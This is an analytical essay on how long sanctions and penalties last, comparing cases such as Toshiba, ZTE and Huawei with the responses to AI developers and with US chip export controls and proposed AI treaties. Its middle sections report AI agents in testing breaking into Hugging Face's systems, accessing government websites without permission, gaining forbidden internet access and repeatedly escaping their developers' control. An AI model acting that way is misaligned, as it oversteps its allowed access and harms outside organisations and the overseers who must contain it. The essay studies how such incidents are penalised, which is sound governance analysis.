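Four factors might explain why some of these penalties ended quickly and others didn't: whether American firms depended on the penalised company or market, whether rivals gained from the penalty, whether one official could grant relief, and whether the US government saw a lasting threat.

| Target | Dependent American firms | Rivals gained | One official could grant relief | Seen as a lasting threat | Outcome |
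|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Corporation | Many | Little chance to | No | No | Escaped the import ban, lost government sales for 3 years |
| Toshiba Machine | Some, mostly exempt | Probably | No | No | Full 3-year import ban |
| Chinese satellite launches | Yes | Yes | Yes, with more obstacles from 1999 | Increasingly, after 1996 | Waivers for 8 years, then a near-total stop |
| Chinese missile exporters | Yes, satellite makers | Few signs | Yes | Partly | 9 and 14 months |
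| ZTE | Yes | Little time to | Yes | Disputed | 89 days |
| Huawei | Yes | Yes | For licences, not for removal from the list | Yes | 7½ years so far |

Every case in the table involves dependent customers and suppliers, so they can't explain why some penalties lasted longer than others, but they help explain the form the penalties took. Toshiba's customers got the parent company spared and won exceptions for parts, and Huawei's suppliers got licences. This fits the earlier argument that licences can prolong a sanction.

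Lobbying by rivals that stood to gain is the weakest explanation for how long these penalties lasted. Ericsson, the Swedish maker of network equipment, was among the companies most likely to benefit from Huawei's exclusion, yet its chief executive publicly criticised Sweden's ban. Ericsson had a large business in China to protect from retaliation. Rivals may have lobbied more quietly elsewhere, but none of these penalties clearly lasted longer because of them.

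Discretion and threat fit the record better. A president could end the three shortest penalties on his own, and he did so as part of a deal with China. Huawei, by contrast, is on the Entity List, and a committee of several departments must vote unanimously to remove it. In December 2019 Congress also barred the Commerce Department from removing Huawei until the department could certify, among other things, that the company had resolved the charges against it. The conviction makes that harder to certify, at least until Huawei's appeal is over.

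These two features are linked. Congress tends to take discretion away when it sees a threat and doesn't trust the president to deal with it. It did this after Clinton's waiver for Loral, tried to do it after Trump's deal with ZTE, and did it again with Huawei. So a president who grants relief too freely may make the next penalty harder to lift. Congress had instead given the president more power to waive sanctions on India and Pakistan, because members wanted them lifted.

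ZTE and Huawei are the most similar cases. Both were Chinese telecoms companies that did business in Iran and hid it, and the same president dealt with both. In 2019 he suggested that Huawei could be part of a trade deal, as ZTE had been. Huawei probably stayed on the list mainly because Washington considered it the greater threat, although a House intelligence committee report had warned about both companies in 2012.

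ZTE also depended more on American technology than Huawei did. The denial order stopped ZTE's business within weeks, which gave it strong reason to accept whatever terms it could get. Huawei faced a looser restriction, designed many of its own chips and had stockpiled parts, so it could hold out. The United States never offered it a settlement comparable to ZTE's.

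## AI developers after safety breaches

The US denial order stopped most of ZTE's business within weeks. No AI developer has received a comparable penalty for a safety breach. Governments have so far responded with investigations, lawsuits, a few fines and some short national blocks. In 2026, the main interruptions to work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were pauses the company imposed on itself.

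### Laws, pledges and accidents

An AI developer can break a law, break a voluntary promise, or lose control of a system by accident. Courts and regulators can punish a breach of law, but a broken promise usually brings only criticism. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of its existing computing power for research on controlling very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the research team never got that share, and by then OpenAI had dissolved the team. Some researchers resigned, but the company paid no fine.

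Laws can make a company's safety pledges binding. Consumer protection law forbids misleading statements, so a company that falsely claims to monitor its tests closely may be breaking it. A newer California law requires large AI developers to follow the safety policies they publish. Even if a company has an accident without breaking a promise or rule, a court can still hold it liable for carelessness.

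In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke state law and failed to follow its own internal policies.

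### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July. On 18 August it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began to roll out a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had delayed over cybersecurity concerns. A week later it reversed its position and called for binding national safety rules (Euronews, *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules*, 2026).

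On 20 September another research model gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, although OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems and fixed the flaws they found.

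These pauses had the advantage of coming much faster than any government's response. California sued four months after the intrusion. OpenAI also fixed real weaknesses before it restarted, so the pauses seem to have ended more because the conditions for restarting were met than because anyone gave in.

But OpenAI decided what to pause, what counted as fixed and when to resume. In the deterrence formula, the violator controlled the hazard rate, so the pauses could do little to deter a breach. The second incident also came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

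### Investigations and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating AI companies during the summer. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, a day after technology executives signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. On 14 October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, whose models had also attacked outside organisations during tests. The agency wanted documents on those incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. By early December no charge or settlement had become public.

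An earlier FTC case gives some reason to doubt that a penalty would last. In 2024 the agency accused Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing tool, of helping customers produce fake reviews. Rytr accepted an order not to sell a review-writing service. Such orders normally run for 20 years, but the FTC set this one aside in December 2025, after about a year, because its new leaders thought the original complaint was legally unsound and the order burdened AI innovation. Attia and colleagues found that governments imposing sanctions are more likely to give up on them after a change of leadership. The Rytr case fits that finding, though the new leaders would say they were correcting a mistake.

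Australia's inquiry concerns a separate set of intrusions. OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government websites without permission in June, during training. The company found this in mid-August but told the first two agencies only on 10 September and the last on 24 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. All the remedies in Stanciuc's account came from OpenAI itself: an apology, an offer to Australian governments and businesses of credits from a $1 billion cyber-defence fund, and a promised taskforce of local experts, which was to propose better reporting rules before the end of 2026. A parliamentary committee scheduled OpenAI's chief strategy officer to answer questions on 6 October. Such a committee can embarrass a company and recommend new laws, but it can't fine anyone.

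California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under a law against unfair and deceptive business practices and the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

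The two sides also disagree about how open the company has been. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80 are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. No court ruling on any of the allegations had become public by early December.

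The penalty OpenAI could face depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. The total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of this size, if each of 80 incidents were one violation, but $5 billion if the court counted a million misled customers. California courts have some freedom in how they count. In a case over the marketing of surgical mesh, they counted individual misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson was penalized about $302 million.

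The order for OpenAI to change its practices could matter more than the money because it could last. A judge would have to agree to lift it, so a president couldn't trade it away in a deal, the way ZTE's denial order was. Bonta or a successor could still settle the case on easier terms. California also has a reason to be careful, because its budget depends partly on the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital for the industry in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped to turn the state's deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, which is modest evidence that commercial interests don't always prevent a penalty, though they could still soften the settlement.

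*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes eight suits that other states filed against OpenAI on 14 October. The suits allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. Florida had already brought a similar case against OpenAI and its chief executive, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Any penalties in these cases would be for the product's design, so they would be little evidence of what follows a loss of control.

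The lack of outside penalties by December doesn't necessarily show leniency, because only five months had passed since the intrusion. ZTE's legal department discussed ways around the American rules in 2011, and the company didn't settle until 2017.

### Revenue after the incident

Customers can also penalise a developer by leaving. OpenAI's reported revenue gives no sign that many did. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 29 September that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion.

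These figures don't prove that customers didn't penalise OpenAI. Both appeared after OpenAI had disclosed the intrusion, so they don't compare revenue before and after it. They also imply growth of up to 75% in less than seven weeks, so fast that the two reports may be using different measures of revenue. Annualised revenue can be one recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, whereas recurring revenue normally includes only subscriptions and similar contracts.

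Even if the figures are accurate and comparable, OpenAI launched a new model between the two reports, which would have brought in customers whatever people thought about the July incident. If OpenAI would have earned $75 billion a year without the incident, customers' reactions cost it $5 billion a year even though revenue rose by $30 billion. As with trade under sanctions, one could estimate this loss by comparing OpenAI with its rivals, but Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, so customers worried about safety had few obviously better alternatives. Businesses on yearly contracts may also wait until renewal to leave.

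### Pledges that can be rewritten

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In its framework, published in May, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign each risk a tier from one to three.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claims that OpenAI has broken California's AI safety law at least three times by releasing models without publishing tiers for them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for a preview of its GPT-5.6 model in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It assessed the later models under an older internal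 policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replies that the older policy doesn't cover loss of control.

Based on the reported facts, the Midas Project has a fair case that OpenAI didn't do what it promised in its framework, but no court has decided whether that broke the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. If its annual revenue is $40 billion, OpenAI takes in that much in about 40 minutes. A fine this small could deter violations only through publicity or by making a later lawsuit easier to win.

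The law also lets the company decide what to promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less.

A company can easily drop a safety pledge. Anthropic's best-known pledge was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Legal risk may have had nothing to do with the change.

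The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, which is Drezner's coalition problem again. The argument against is that a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, as it does in a close race. Anthropic withdrew the pledge rather than breaking it, so there was no breach to punish.

### European powers, used and unused

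Developers have more at stake under the European Union's AI Act than under SB 53. Those that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from cyberattack. These duties began in August 2025 for new models. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them, including through fines, only on 2 August 2026. That was less than a month after the intrusion at Hugging Face.

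The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales. On sales of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, more than ZTE paid under its first settlement. The Commission can also make a developer restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. A restriction would stay in force over time, so it could be gradually loosened, unlike a fine, which is paid once.

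By early December the Commission had used neither power. Its steps so far have all been requests for information:

- In late August it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures.
- In October it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, in what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of the rules.
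- On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic did report incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, citing unnamed sources. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

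It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about its reach, because it exempts research and some think it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. This makes practical sense, because a model that attacks a European company does the same harm whether or not its developer has released it. But it seems to be a strained reading of the exemption, and a company facing a billion-dollar fine would probably challenge it in court.

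The United States may also object. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg says the proceedings could raise tensions. If the EU wanted something from Washington on trade or defence, it would have a reason to settle for less, as the United States did with ZTE when it wanted something from China.

### National blocks

A few governments have blocked an AI service within their borders. These blocks are the best evidence of how long restrictions last, because most have a known start and end. All of them concerned privacy or harmful content, and none followed an AI system's escape from a test.

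| Block | Start | End | Length | What the company did or promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 4 weeks | Explained its use of data, let people object to it, added an age check |
| New downloads of DeepSeek in South Korea | 15 February 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 10 weeks | Revised its privacy policy and its transfers of users' data |
| Grok in Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | 3 weeks | Promised safeguards in writing |
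| Grok in Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 12 days | Added safeguards |
| Grok in the Philippines | Mid-January 2026 | Late January 2026 | About a week | Promised to remove image-manipulation tools |

Italy's data protection authority acted after a leak of ChatGPT users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data and didn't check users' ages. In April it published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month, and the service returned two days before that deadline. OpenAI had not yet met every condition, as it had until September to introduce a fuller age check. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine over the same conduct. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

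The three blocks on Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, came after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia lifted its block conditionally and said it could restore the block if violations continued. This works like a small snapback that one government can trigger without a vote by others.

Under the earlier definitions, these restrictions ended through compliance, at least in form. But they were lifted so quickly that each company lost only a few weeks of business in one country. Italy came closest to imposing a real penalty, because it issued a fine as well as requiring fixes.

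The blocks also became less effective before they ended. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days after the ChatGPT block and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that disguise a user's location. The study measures the block's impact on users, not on OpenAI, but it suggests that a national block on an online service can lose much of its effect within days, far faster than any of the trade sanctions weakened.

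On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority also blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The company had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The block was still in force that summer, by which time it had lasted about five times as long as the one on ChatGPT.

### Testing the company comparison

Judging by ZTE, Huawei and the other penalised companies, a penalty tends to be short when one official can lift it and longer when the government imposing it sees a lasting threat, while customers' dependence on the company mainly affects what form the penalty takes. There are too few AI cases to test this properly. Only six AI penalties have a known length, namely five completed blocks and the rescinded Rytr order. Three of the blocks concerned the same product in the same month, so there are only about four independent cases.

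The limited evidence fits the comparison. In each of the five completed blocks, the government could restore access without new legislation and did not treat the service as a lasting threat. The longest block lasted ten weeks. But the cases hardly differ on these two features, so they can't show whether either feature affected how long the blocks lasted. The governments may have lifted the blocks simply because the companies cooperated.

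Italy's two blocks are a better test because the same authority imposed both and could have lifted either. It lifted the block within weeks for the company that negotiated, but kept it in place for the company that denied its authority. Since the authority had discretion in both cases, discretion can't explain the difference. The companies' cooperation probably does, though distrust of a Chinese company may have contributed. South Korea let DeepSeek return after it changed its practices, which also suggests that cooperation mattered.

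Dependent customers may have mattered less in these cases than they did for Toshiba or Huawei. Italians who relied on ChatGPT could often get around the block, so they had less reason to lobby against it. Customers would have more reason to lobby if a regulator made a developer withdraw a model that thousands of European businesses had built into their own products. Those businesses would be in the position of Toshiba's American customers in 1987, and if the comparison holds, they would win exceptions before the restriction took effect.

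The pending American cases will better test how much officials' discretion affects how long restrictions last. If it matters as much as it seemed to for ZTE, a court order won by California should outlast any settlement with the FTC, whose commissioners can reopen their own orders, as they did for Rytr.

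## Chip controls as a penalty for states that break AI agreements

No state has faced sanctions for breaking an AI safety agreement. No major power has signed a binding agreement that limits how capable its AI systems may become, so none has had such a limit to break. The American and Chinese presidents agreed to improve communication about AI risks when they met in May and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

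The nearest evidence is the US controls on selling advanced AI chips to China. The US adopted them as a precaution because it feared what China might do with the chips, especially in its armed forces. China broke no agreement by buying the chips, so easing the controls doesn't amount to forgiving a violation. The controls are relevant because several proposed AI agreements would deny chips to states that cheat or stay outside, and the controls show how well the main supplier can keep chips from a very large customer.

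### Four years of tightening and easing

Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell China the most powerful of these chips, or the machines that make them. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers, which did not need a licence. A year later the department extended the requirement to those versions, and Nvidia designed an even weaker chip, the H20.

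In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, which stopped the sales. About three months later it said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to a trade deal under which China would resume selling rare earth magnets. Nvidia then agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. But Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

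In December 2025, after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Under the rule that followed in January, as described by Financial Express (2026), officials would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. A seller could ship no more than half as many chips to China and Macau as it shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The government charged a 25% tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

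The tariff could bring the US government up to $600 million on sales of $2.4 billion. That is trivial next to the federal budget, but raising revenue is odd for a security control, because officials who refuse a licence also give up money.

### Licences without deliveries

By 11 May 2026, officials had approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) takes the figure from licensing records that a House committee released in November. That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that sellers had applied to ship. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent could each buy 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. The records list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped".

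In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. If they cost $30,000 each, that was about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved for the two makers together.

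Much of the resistance again came from Beijing. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter, and Kessler's testimony implies that most of them arrived after mid-July. Nvidia may not have booked them as sales yet, or the estimate may be too high.

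On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. So for most of a year, American policy on the H200 was far looser than before, but the number of chips reaching Chinese data centres rose much less than one would expect from the licences.

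### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how this trade grew. An October 2023 rule barred exporting the chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't specify whether renting counted. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had also advised that selling computing as a service wasn't an export. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of advanced American chips.

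The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that has argued against H200 sales to China, estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips about 22%. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports both figures. If they are right, nearly half of China's AI computing power came from hardware that the United States would not have let Chinese companies buy directly. The smuggling figure in particular is a rough guess, because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. CNAS, another American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

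Other evidence confirms that smuggling happens on a large scale, but not how large. A US indictment alleges that one company sent China at least $510 million of servers. When a US officer came to check on them in a Southeast Asian warehouse, the company allegedly showed him dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical traces in leading Chinese AI models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. That would be good evidence of access to banned chips but weaker evidence of smuggling, since the developers could have rented the chips abroad.

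On 16 November 2026 the United States moved to restrict the renting of computing power. Under the new rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence to give companies based in China, or in 21 other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. Chips that run recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

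The rule took effect on 19 November and also covers chips that foreign data centres already own. Operators with large Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those customers. A day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai company that Mint links to Alibaba's computing supply, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China". These are early reactions, and the number of licences officials grant will be the first real test. If the rule ended all remote access, China would lose about 24% of its AI computing, or 16% if smuggling replaced a third of the loss.

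Enforcement will depend on a small number of people. The United States had eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and tighter licensing among the possible consequences.

### Lobbying, diplomacy, security and refusal

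Nvidia lobbied hard for the right to sell chips to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for months that keeping American chips out would help Chinese competitors. Nvidia's top lawyer told a House committee in December 2026 that Kessler had shared the planned sale conditions with the company. Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and the lawyer explained the Chinese companies' position to US officials on a call, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It isn't clear whether officials changed anything as a result. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

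Diplomacy explains the timing of the US concessions better than Nvidia's lobbying does. The US reopened H20 sales during a bargain with China over magnets, and approved H200 sales after Trump met Xi. Nvidia's lobbying was fairly steady while the policy swung back and forth, and it failed to win approval for Blackwell sales. Still, the lobbying probably made each concession easier to offer.

Security fears explain what stayed banned and most of what happened in November. Huang resigned that month over an affair with a woman whom US authorities suspect of helping Chinese intelligence, and the rule on renting came out a few days later. China denies that she is a spy. The scandal may have affected when the rule came out, but officials can't have written its 132 pages in a few days. They also issued it three days before Trump was due to meet Xi, although diplomacy was a reason to wait.

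The US government was divided over the rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reads this unusual wording as a sign of the split. It adds that the Bureau had earlier asked Congress for a law covering remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act without one. A data centre that loses its Chinese customers could use that history to challenge the rule in court.

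Beijing's refusal, rather than any of these American motives, explains why so few approved chips arrived. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes a Georgetown University researcher who says China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and American policy has given it good reason. The United States allowed, banned and again allowed H20 sales within four months, so a buyer who saw this would be unwise to depend on the H200.

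After the rule was issued, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November. But Trump and Xi met warmly two days later, and Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). China's strongest leverage is its minerals, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump pressed for it, as WSB Radio's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports. By early December, Nvidia hadn't announced that it would resume shipments, and the rule was still in force.

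Nvidia had less money at stake than its lobbying might suggest. Its licensed sales to China were about 2% of its $115.8 billion in revenue for the quarter. The investment bank Jefferies thought the rule on renting could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data centre revenue over the next year. Kress replied that it would cost nothing overall, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If she is right, denying chips to one buyer costs the seller unusually little while chips are scarce, but would cost more in a glut.

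### What the proposed agreements would do to a cheat

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, published a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run that uses more than a trillion trillion calculations and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. They would also monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a threshold less than a fortieth of the one in the American rule on renting. Countries outside the coalition would be denied AI chips.

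Under the draft, if a state cheats, other members begin with economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there's no time. If that fails, any member may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and destroying data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published another treaty draft online, with much the same enforcement terms, to accompany their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

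Neither draft sets a minimum length for the sanctions or requires members to lift them together, so each government could end its own whenever it liked. This is the backsliding problem Drezner describes, and no institution would contain it. The Security Council wouldn't help against the two states that matter most, because the United States and China could each veto any resolution against themselves.

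The drafts therefore rely on force against a major power, but a government probably would not bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders should accept even that risk, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. The threat is believable only if the potential cheat knows that the leaders making it share this expectation. Otherwise, if China or the United States cheats, the other will most likely resume its own AI development. That would restore the situation before the agreement, the outcome Iklé thought a cheat would happily risk.

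*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) relies on trade restrictions alone for enforcement. It proposes an international organisation that would inspect how well each country regulates AI and certify those that meet a common standard. Members would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips and other inputs. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that dropped them early would risk losing its own certificate.

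This scheme handles backsliding much better than the MIRI drafts do. If a major power cheated, it would lose its certificate, and the organisation could later lift the penalty for everyone by restoring the certificate. But AI may soon contribute to the design or shipping of most manufactured goods, so a strict reading of the import ban would stop most trade with China or the United States. Governments would more likely find a reason to leave the certificate in place.

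The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for this scheme, has already run into that difficulty. This international body sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with poor controls, which banks then treat with more suspicion. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but by late 2025 it still hadn't blacklisted Russia, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

All three proposals are also limited by the controls that already exist. A penalty can only take away what the target would otherwise have, so if China can't buy Blackwell chips while it behaves well, the threat of losing them can't restrain it. By the latest figures, the United States could have withheld licensed sales of about $10 billion a year, and China had refused many of those chips anyway. An agreement that relied on chip denial would first have to let its members buy good chips, which American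 officials who see China as a lasting threat would resist. Trager and colleagues' certificate at least offers the right bargain, because members in good standing keep their access.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A ban on chip imports does more damage the longer it lasts, because chips wear out and newer ones soon make them uncompetitive. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so a state that has made enough for a bomb can wait out a ban on nuclear trade. Suppose a country owns a million AI chips and buys 500,000 more each year. Even if none of its old chips fail, it has 20% fewer after six months without imports than it would have had, and 50% fewer after two years. The damage also grew with time when lenders stopped making new commitments to India. For a chip ban, d in the deterrence formula is negative at first.

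But better methods let a violator do more with the chips it already has. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, though anything from five to 14 months fits their data. At that rate, a frozen stock of chips could do after two years what would have taken eight times as many at the start. Denying chips would still keep the violator behind countries with the same methods and more chips, but it wouldn't keep the violator below a fixed danger level, which is what a safety agreement is for. This is presumably why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips.

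The best argument for chip denial is that supply is concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Uranium and nuclear equipment come from many countries, but a few governments could enforce a chip ban, which makes Drezner's coalition problem much easier. But smugglers have moved large numbers of chips, which are far smaller and easier to resell than a reactor. A ban also encourages the target to build its own industry, as China has done with Huawei.

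Concentration also makes the penalty one-sided. If the United States broke an AI agreement, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off their main military protector, and neither is likely to try. China's leaders would see that the penalty threatens China but not the United States. They could demand a penalty to use against the United States, most obviously restrictions on mineral exports, but then each side could use its restrictions to get the other's lifted sooner, which is roughly how the H20 ban of 2025 ended.

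Nobody can recall a trained model either, because it is a set of files that its owner can copy and hide on a few disks. Iraq and South Africa could dismantle equipment in front of inspectors, but a state that claims to have deleted a model can't prove that no copy survives. Like a nuclear test, a forbidden training run leaves knowledge that nobody can take back. However, the state still needs many chips to use a large model heavily, so denying it chips can limit what it gains from the model.

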